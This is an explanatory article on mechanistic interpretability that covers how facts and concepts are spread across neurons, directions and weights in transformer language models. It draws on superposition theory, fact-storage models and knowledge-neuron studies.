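# How knowledge is distributed across neurons and directions in transformer residual streams

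## What it means for knowledge to be distributed in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training on a large body of text gives the model knowledge such as the capitals of countries, the rules of French spelling, and which drugs interact badly. Training does this by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, so the knowledge isn't in a table that a person could read. When the model runs, it uses the weights to compute another set of numbers, its activations, which are specific to the input text. A given fact or concept might occupy a few identifiable places in the weights and activations, or a great many. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a fact, delete dangerous knowledge, or read what a model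 has computed about its input.

Knowledge in transformers is usually described as "distributed". That may well be right, but the word covers at least four claims, and a good experiment can test one without testing the others. Telling them apart requires a picture of how a transformer works. We can build that picture from a single prompt, "The capital of France is", which any competent model continues with "Paris".

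### From "France" to "Paris"

The model looks up a vector for each token of the prompt. This is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream at each position is a vector with 4,096 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added, and an addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary using an output matrix, the unembedding, which holds a vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the stream. At the position of "is", the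 highest score should go to "Paris".

Those dot products are the simplest case of reading a direction. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, and its value on an input is the activation's projection onto it. The "Paris" vector in the unembedding, scaled to length one, gives a "Paris" direction. Much of the research on concepts in language models is a search for other directions whose values track a concept, such as "is a country" or "is in French", across texts.

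Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head working at the position of "is" computes a weight for every position up to and including its own, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues point out that a head determines which positions to read from and what to copy from them in separate computations, with separate parameters.

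The other part, the feed-forward block or MLP, works on each position by itself. It contains thousands of hidden units, the MLP neurons, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Here x is the stream after normalization, kᵢ is the neuron's read vector, wᵢ is its write vector, and f is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron responds to one pattern in the stream and adds one fixed vector back, scaled by the strength of the response. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the read vector a key and the write vector a value. Newer models such as Llama use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream to get aᵢ. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the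 same description to gated neurons, since each one still scales a single write vector.

Many neurons usually matter to a layer's summed output. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, with 4,096 neurons per layer, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the highest-scoring vocabulary token for the layer's total output was not the highest-scoring token for any single neuron's write vector.

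Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the capital-city prompt through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 15 countries and 15 phrasings. Late in the network, two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attend mostly to the country's name and copy it to the final position. Applying the unembedding to the unfinished stream shows the country becoming prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtaking it at layer 10. A deep MLP does much of the conversion from country to capital by adding a component that points toward "Paris" once "France" is in the stream at the last position.

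### Knowledge in the weights, information in the activations

"Knowledge" could refer to two things in this example. One is the association between France and Paris, which is in the weights whether or not anyone types the prompt. The other is the vector at the last position that points toward "Paris", which exists only while the model processes this text.

A prompt can also put information into the activations that contradicts the weights. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) examines prompts that state a different capital from the one the model memorized, so that the model can either copy the capital in the prompt or recall the memorized one. It measures how much each attention head's addition to the residual stream raises one answer over the other, and finds some heads that consistently promote the memorized capital and others that consistently promote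 the one in the prompt. On such an input, the activations may contain both capitals, though only the memorized one was already in the weights.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used their exploration tool to edit GPT-2 XL so that it names Paris as the capital of Germany. Such an edit aims to change the answer however the question is later phrased, whereas a false sentence in the prompt affects only that prompt.

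If a researcher can decode "Paris" from the residual stream at layer 10, the information is in the activations there, on that input, but this alone does not identify the weights that put it there. Many neurons can also contribute to information that lies along a single direction in the stream. If p is the "Paris" direction, the MLP's contribution along p is Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·p), which may have hundreds of sizable terms, one for each contributing neuron.

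### Which axes mean something

Activations are lists of numbers. There is a reason to treat each MLP neuron as a unit with its own function, but to a first approximation, there is no reason to treat individual entries of the residual stream that way.

Elhage and colleagues call a basis (a set of axes) privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with it. MLP neurons have such a basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The nonlinearity treats the neuron axes differently from tilted axes, so rotating the neuron activations generally changes what the network computes.

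Rotating a transformer's residual stream changes the coordinates of its vectors but not what the model computes, provided the weights are rotated to match. If any rotation R of the 4,096-dimensional stream is applied to every stream vector x and to every read and write vector in the model, a neuron that used to compute k·x now computes (Rk)·(Rx). This is the same number, so later steps are unaffected. The normalization between the stream and each layer also allows this if it is RMSNorm, the common kind, because RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026), on optimization methods for large models, gives the exact condition, which is that the same R must be applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix.

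Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The set was about 100 times smaller when they chose among neuron activations than when they chose among coordinates of the MLP's output, one matrix multiplication later. They suggest that the gap arises because neuron activations have a privileged basis.

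*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differ only in their random starting point. A dictionary of directions learned from one copy fails completely on another, but after a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it again explains 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations look statistically like random ones, so a given coordinate in one copy generally has nothing to do with the same coordinate in another.

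In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the stream are exceptions because they take enormous values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions in a typical layer of a model with 1,280 coordinates. The architecture gives no reason for large values to sit on single axes, so they looked for the cause in training. The outliers remained when they replaced the normalization with one that doesn't depend on the axes. To test for rounding effects, they rotated a whole trained model, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream.

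That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as their provisional explanation. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives the reasoning through a thought experiment in which you rotate a network's parameters, train it, then undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one because it rescales each parameter's update separately. Newer support comes from a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with another optimizer. The model lacks the usual outliers, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out.

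The outlier dimensions apparently don't hold knowledge of the "Paris" kind. The most extreme ones, called massive activations, reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates them at coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that they occur at only a few tokens and produce nearly constant vectors there, so they act more like extra fixed parameters than like information about the text. They could be suppressed without making the model worse at language. Their coordinates also vary between training runs. McClendon and colleagues found no overlap among the three largest across three runs of Pythia-410m. Training can therefore single out a few axes in the stream, for reasons that seem to have little to do with facts, while the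 rest remain close to arbitrary.

### Grandmother cells

The debate over whether single units represent concepts is much older than transformers. Around 1969, the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT a made-up story about a surgeon who removes every cell in a patient's brain that responds to the patient's mother, then moves on to "grandmother cells". The name stuck, mostly as a joke, for the idea that a brain has a separate cell for each concept, which is called a localist representation. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

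Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart made the case for distributed patterns in artificial networks in 1986. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount, Hinton showed in the same year that networks can learn such patterns, with individual neurons still encoding recognizable features of the concepts. Paul Smolensky, also in 1986, argued that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its neurons at all. Neuroscience has not settled on either extreme. In 2005 a team recording from epilepsy patients found cells that fired for photographs of Jennifer Aniston, and one that fired both for pictures of Halle Berry and for her written name. The team took this as evidence for sparse coding, with few cells per concept, and not for grandmother cells. (Language models have candidates of their own, neurons that respond to one particular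 entity.)

The classic definition of a distributed representation says that each concept is represented by many units and that each unit helps represent many concepts. Neither claim implies the other, since many units may represent a single concept and nothing else, and one unit may represent ten concepts that use no other unit. Transformers complicate the definition further because they also have directions that don't correspond to any single unit, and because more than one of their many layers can do the same job.

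### Four questions inside one word

Spread, dimension, sharing and redundancy are separate aspects of how knowledge is distributed. Spread is the number of coordinates (neurons or residual-stream axes) on which a single direction has weight. Dimension is the number of independent directions needed to read out or remove a concept by a stated method. Sharing means that several concepts or facts use the same neuron, direction or parameters. Redundancy means that separate components or routes could each yield the same fact.

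Suppose, to take an artificially clean case, that one neuron fires when a prompt asks for the capital of France and at no other time, and that it writes a vector toward "Paris". Counted over neurons, the spread is one. The dimension is one as well, with no sharing and no redundancy, which makes this a grandmother cell. Now change one thing at a time:

- The same neuron also fires on Hebrew text. Spread and dimension stay at one, but there is sharing.
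- Three hundred neurons each fire weakly on the prompt and write the same vector, and the answer needs all of them. The spread over neurons is 300. The dimension is still one, and there is no redundancy.
- A second neuron, five layers further on, could produce "Paris" without the first. The fact has a backup, though each route is as local as can be.
- The concept is France's position on the map rather than its capital. Reading it out takes two directions, for latitude and longitude, even if each of them sits on a single neuron.

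A headline that knowledge of France "is distributed" would fit every one of these arrangements and would not distinguish among them.

The evidence from real models on sharing and dimension varies in quality. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 text snippets that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons, and the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these patterns may be closely related, so the average is a rough guide to how many separate concepts a neuron serves. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on sets of tightly constrained prompts, the part of the stream that the output matrix uses to produce a prediction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. A quantity can therefore involve nearly every coordinate of the stream and still be low-dimensional.

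Several components can contribute to an answer without being redundant. Lv and colleagues found that the layer-9 head that carries "France" to the end of the prompt can also turn countries into capitals by itself. When they fed it only a country's initial embedding, its output still included some correct capitals. This appears to be a second route to the answer, alongside the MLP. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes four mechanisms that add up to one recalled fact, using prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of". Some attention heads attend to the athlete and mostly promote the correct sport. Others attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports at once. These heads cannot pick out the right sport, so they are no backup for the heads that attend to the athlete. Testing whether two components are redundant requires removing each one separately and then both together. If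 the answer survives each single removal and fails only when both are gone, the components are redundant. If removing one is enough to destroy the answer, the model needed them jointly.

### 1,365 coordinates, or one

Spread is the sense of "distributed" that most invites a number, and also the one where a number can most easily mislead. A common way to count the coordinates that matter in a vector v, with no cutoff for which entries are too small, is the participation ratio:

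PR(v) = (Σvᵢ²)² / Σvᵢ⁴

A vector that lies along one axis scores 1. A vector with equal weight on k axes and nothing elsewhere scores k.

Take a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah explain, its entries behave like independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with a size of roughly 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The squares sum to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096. For a Gaussian the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square, which makes Σvᵢ⁴ about 4,096 × 3/4,096², or 3/4,096. The participation ratio is therefore about 4,096/3, or 1,365. (The 3 is the Gaussian's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Elhage and colleagues used it as their test for a privileged basis: in a stream without one, the kurtosis should come out at 3, and in their trained model it was far higher.)

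So a random direction already "uses" about 1,365 coordinates, and a "France" direction that spreads over 1,300 coordinates of the residual stream is roughly what chance would give. The figure also depends on the choice of coordinates rather than on what the model computes. Let R be a rotation that carries the "France" direction onto the first axis. If we apply R throughout the weights, as described above, the model gives the same output on every prompt, but the participation ratio of the "France" direction becomes 1.

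The number of neurons that contribute to an output is meaningful. Each neuron contributes aᵢ(wᵢ·p) to the "Paris" direction, and the participation ratio of these contributions measures roughly how many neurons are involved. Values of 5 and 1,000 would describe different networks, because no rotation of the neuron axes can turn one into the other while preserving the computation. Renumbering the neurons does preserve the computation, but it leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

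Outlier dimensions can also make the participation ratio misleading when someone applies it to a whole activation vector instead of a direction. If 4,095 entries have size 1 and one outlier has size 1,000, the ratio is about 1.01, close to its value for a vector with a single nonzero coordinate. Yet everything that distinguishes a prompt about France from one about Germany may lie in the other 4,095 coordinates.

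Every rotation preserves lengths, angles and the number of independent directions. We can therefore ask how many dimensions a piece of knowledge occupies in the residual stream, and how much it shares with other knowledge, as long as we measure sharing by the overlap between directions and not by the coordinates they have in common. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a rotation can align at most 4,096 directions with the axes, and only if they are all perpendicular to one another. If a model uses more directions than that, which researchers call superposition, no choice of axes gives every concept its own axis.

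## How many concepts and facts can share one space in theory

A large language model plausibly represents far more features than its residual stream has perpendicular directions. A feature is a property of the text, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", that has its own direction. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading the value of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

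Whether the price is worth paying depends mostly on how often features are active at the same time.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network has to store two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can give the features opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1, which is also correct. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both estimates are 0.

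Both features are active at once with probability p², which produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ alone and always guessing 0 for f₂ gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features get rarer. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and fifty times larger, 0.01, without it.

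The ReLU is essential here because the best linear estimate of either feature from h explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### What the toy models learned

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether ordinary training finds such arrangements by itself. Their networks receive a list x of n synthetic features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

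h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a vector of learned offsets. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance Iᵢ. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps predict text.

When a network has only two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

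A version of the network without the final ReLU never does this. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap between them. In the linear network, the increase in the second term always outweighs the gain from fitting in an extra feature. The ReLU changes this because, when only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes another feature's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative offset can remove small positive overlaps too. As sparsity increases, a larger share of the inputs with any active features have only one, so most of the interference becomes harmless.

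Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks dropped that feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or used the dimension only for the second feature, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the core results. The Redwood team also found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions, which is a good reason not to assume the same boundaries in a language model. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the pentagons and other regular shapes are also at least partly peculiar to the toy setup.

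The toy-model experiments on correlated features are more relevant to which pieces of knowledge share dimensions. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, the network places them side by side, and under more pressure it merges them into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, because they are never active at the same time and so cannot interfere. If language models behave the same way, two concepts could share a dimension because they never occur together. The toy model contains no facts about the world, so this prediction still needs to be checked.

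Later work with the same setup varies other conditions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and still finds a regime in which the network overlaps some features and drops others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that more frequent features are better represented, and that weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, changes the amount of superposition. The amount of sharing therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data.

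Superposition is different from spreading features across neurons. If two features lie along two neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions: they must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several concepts doesn't establish either condition. Such neurons can form even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, when the random starting weights happen to push several features toward the same neuron and training leaves them there.

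### 28,000 nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along axis one, the cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of the second vector. The entries of a random unit vector have a typical size of 1/√d, as in the participation-ratio calculation above, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

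Now choose N random vectors and ask that no pair have a cosine larger than ε in size. For a single pair, the chance of breaking the limit is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (mathematicians call this the union bound). The sum is below N²exp(−dε²/2), which stays at or below 1 as long as

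N ≤ exp(dε²/4)

If the chance of failure is below 1, some set of N vectors must satisfy the limit. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and N is about 28,000.

The formula is very sensitive to ε. Allowing overlaps up to 0.2 raises N to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Tightening the limit to 0.05 lowers N to 13, even though 4,096 perpendicular vectors would fit with no overlap at all. The formula gives a number of vectors that will certainly fit, which can be far below the maximum. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues state for unit vectors in general, gives a minimum for the largest overlap. With 28,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.014 or more.

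### How many features can be active at once

Fitting directions into a space is only useful if a later layer can read them, and the number of features active on the same input limits how well it can. Suppose a layer reads feature i by projecting onto its direction while k other features are active at strength 1. The result is the value of feature i plus k random cosines, each with variance 1/d, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 10/64, or about 0.16, against a signal of 1.

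If the layer treats a reading above 0.5 as "present", an absent feature's reading has to be off by 3.2 standard deviations to cause an error, which happens only about once in 1,500 inputs. But with 28,000 features, around 19 absent ones would pass the threshold on a typical input. Getting that number below one tenth requires doubling the dimensions to about 8,200.

The number of dimensions needed depends on how strong a guarantee is required. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that, when k of m features are active, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough to read the features linearly with high probability on a given input. A guarantee for every possible combination of k active features requires more dimensions. In the worst case, 100 active features could all overlap with feature i in the same direction, and at 0.1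 each their interference would add up to 10 and obscure the signal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that about k² log m dimensions suffice for this stronger guarantee and that nearly that many are necessary. If the readout doesn't have to be linear, the number of dimensions required for every combination drops to about k log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

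Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction a feature is written in from the direction used to read it. Interference arises when one feature's reading direction overlaps with another's writing direction. Two features written at 60 degrees to each other in a plane have a cosine of 0.5, yet a layer can read each one perfectly along a direction perpendicular to the other's writing direction. Two concept directions with a large cosine may therefore interfere, but they do not necessarily do so.

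All these formulas let the number of features grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as k stays fixed. In a language model k may not stay fixed, because if each feature is active on a fixed fraction of inputs, a model with more features has more of them active at once. Under this assumption, Elhage and colleagues show that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a multiplier that depends on sparsity. Ignoring a constant factor that the theory does not specify, the multiplier is about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1 percent of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1 percent of the time.

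Features can thus share a space, with little interference when they are rarely active. Predicting how much sharing a given model does requires measuring how many features it has, how often each is active, which ones occur together, and how later layers read them.

### Computing with shared neurons

Layers must compute with features as well as carry them, so Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can do this in superposition. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. Each neuron handled a single feature when features were always active, but many when each feature was active one time in a thousand. At frequencies in between, the most important features had their own neurons while the rest shared.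 *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the computation in these early toy models is largely trivial, and later work has turned to harder tasks.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes, approximately, whether both features are active in every pair among m features. The layer uses on the order of m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100.

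*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, and that the number of parameters must grow slightly faster than the number of features computed. This does not contradict the result for combining every pair, because the limit covers networks able to perform any task in a large family, such as combining any chosen list of pairs. The weights then have to record which list was chosen, whereas combining every pair is one fixed task that needs no such record.

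The number of dimensions a layer needs depends partly on how errors are counted. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a layer that computes logical functions of superposed features. Making the average number of errors approach zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability, because many outputs occasionally fail together.

Facts are like arbitrary lists. Nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris", so the model's parameters have to store the link. Two theories differ on which parameters store it.

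### Facts as key-value pairs

In the associative-memory account, which Bietti and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2023, a weight matrix is a sum of stored pairs:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

The keys kᵢ and values vᵢ are unit vectors. Each key stands for a question, such as "France, capital", and its value stands for the answer. Multiplying W by the key kⱼ gives vⱼ plus the sum of the other values vᵢ, each weighted by the overlap kᵢ·kⱼ. If the keys are nearly perpendicular, the right answer dominates. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains that this reading still holds under superposition because the associations are between directions, so no neuron has to correspond to a key.

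The same reasoning gives the matrix's capacity. When the model scores a wrong answer, each of the N stored pairs contributes a product of two random cosines, with a standard deviation of 1/d, so the total noise is √N/d. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 100,000 pairs has noise of about 0.08, which leaves the right answer clearly ahead. With a million pairs the noise reaches 0.24, and some of the million wrong answers will score higher than the right one. The limit is somewhat below d², the number of entries in the matrix, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025 for a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings. It stores facts using a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of subjects times the number of facts about each.

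Facts can be easy to separate even when they share every parameter. Each entry of W contains a contribution from every fact, but subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ from W removes fact j and barely affects the others. In practice, the difficulty is finding the keys and values and dealing with keys that are far from perpendicular.

### Facts inside the embedding

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that the facts may be stored in the embeddings instead. A subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute. A person's embedding would contain a component for birthplace, another for occupation and so on, and the MLP only has to select the component for the requested attribute. A simple selector could subtract a large constant from all the other components, so that ReLU sets them to zero.

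They prove that for N subjects and R relations, an embedding dimension on the order of R log N is enough, with an MLP of similar width. This MLP is far smaller than a lookup table with a neuron for each of the NR facts, but the model doesn't compress the facts. Every subject has its own embedding, and they note that the total number of parameters is about the same as with the lookup table. In one experiment, they randomly assign answers for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, which take about 690,000 bits to write down. The smallest embedding dimension at which their model learned every answer was 128, where the subjects' embeddings contain about 524,000 numbers.

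The model in these experiments is a single-layer transformer trained on random facts. In a control, its embeddings were frozen at their random starting values, so the other weights had to store the facts. Memorizing 16 relations then took 512 dimensions. When the embeddings could learn, the dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, N. When they were frozen, it grew in proportion to N for an MLP of fixed width, and with the square root of N for an MLP that widened along with the embeddings. In both frozen cases, the number of trainable MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, as the associative account predicts.

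The researchers then used a freeze-and-swap test to check what the MLP had learned. After training, they fitted a linear map for each relation that reads the answer from a subject's embedding. They froze the trained weights, drew a new set of random facts, and used the maps to compute new subject embeddings that encode the new answers. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without any retraining. It could not have done this by memorizing the old facts, so it had learned to select answers from the embeddings, where the facts were stored.

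The errors of undersized models support the same conclusion. With 24 to 48 dimensions, 78 to 84 percent of the mistakes were correct facts about the right subject that answered a different question, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. Chance would produce 0.37 percent. At the same accuracy, these mistakes made up 39 percent of errors when embeddings were frozen, compared with 84 percent when they were not. The two ways of storing facts therefore produce different patterns of error when a model has too little capacity, and researchers could look for these patterns in larger models.

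Geometric storage needs much more capacity to answer questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer k-step questions directly, a model needs either an MLP with a width on the order of NR or an embedding that holds on the order of Rᵏ answers. With 16 relations, the embedding would have to hold 256 answers per subject for two steps and 4,096 for three. A model that writes out the intermediate answers avoids this problem because it can look up the next embedding at each step.

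The evidence for pretrained models is preliminary. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes (linear functions) on five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Phi-4, to predict the answer's unembedding vector from the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average score across models at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. On a separate benchmark of facts that three of the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

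These results show that a subject's vector often contains its attributes in linear form, but not that a later MLP selects among them, since the team ran the causal tests only on the small synthetic models. The attributes were also harder to read at the start of the network (0.44 for people) than at the best layers, 50 to 80 percent of the way through, so the layers in between must add them or make them easier to read. MLPs working as associative memories could well do this, in which case both accounts would be true of the same model at different depths.

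### Interference in the weights

If features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. For example, if 4,096 features influence 4,096 output tokens through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, there are 16.8 million feature-token pairs. The strength of each connection is called a virtual weight, and it comes from multiplying the matrices along the path. Those matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set the virtual weights independently, and some will be large only as a side effect of others.

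*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrated such side effects in small networks whose intended connections were known. Two copies trained from different random starting points both had strong intended connections, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then wrote out every virtual weight among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They defined a virtual weight's effectiveness as how much it changes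 the model's output probabilities, averaged over the training text, and its helpfulness as how much the loss rises when they remove it. A harmful weight therefore has negative helpfulness.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. This path goes directly from input token to output token without using the transcoder, so badly chosen features can't explain the result.

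Size was a poor guide to which weights matter, because helpful and harmful weights appeared at every magnitude. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were useful and pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, but those of a feature for French word endings pointed to Arabic script. Effectiveness was more informative. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1, for a model whose training loss was about 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

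Much of what superposition adds to the weights is therefore removable noise, at least in this small model. But the 15 percent of weights left after the heavier pruning still number about 50 million, 17 times the parameter count of the original transformer. Pruning to 1 percent, roughly the original count, badly damages the model. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues suspect that so many weights matter because of the choice of features, since the same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. They doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would allow much more pruning with these features.

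## What studies of single neurons find

MLP neurons are a good place to look for any knowledge that a transformer stores in a few identifiable places, because the nonlinearity gives each neuron a separate role that residual stream coordinates lack. A large model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, so researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to examine, and that rule strongly affects how localized the knowledge appears.

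### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base, a 12-layer model from Google that fills in missing words. They took 27,738 facts, each with several phrasings such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each of the model's 36,864 neurons by its contribution to the correct answer. Let P(a) be the probability of that answer when the neuron has activation a, and let A be its normal activation on the prompt. The score is

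A ∫₀¹ P′(tA) dt

In practice, the method approximates the integral by raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the answer's probability. If nothing else in the layer changes, the integral equals P(A) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if this one neuron were set to zero.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then discarded any that did not recur across most phrasings of the fact, which should remove neurons that respond to one particular wording. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact.

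That number is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact involves, because the researchers adjusted the cutoff for "most phrasings" for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. When the researchers instead chose the most active neurons, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. The attribution score therefore selects neurons that are specific to a relation and, to a lesser extent, to a fact.

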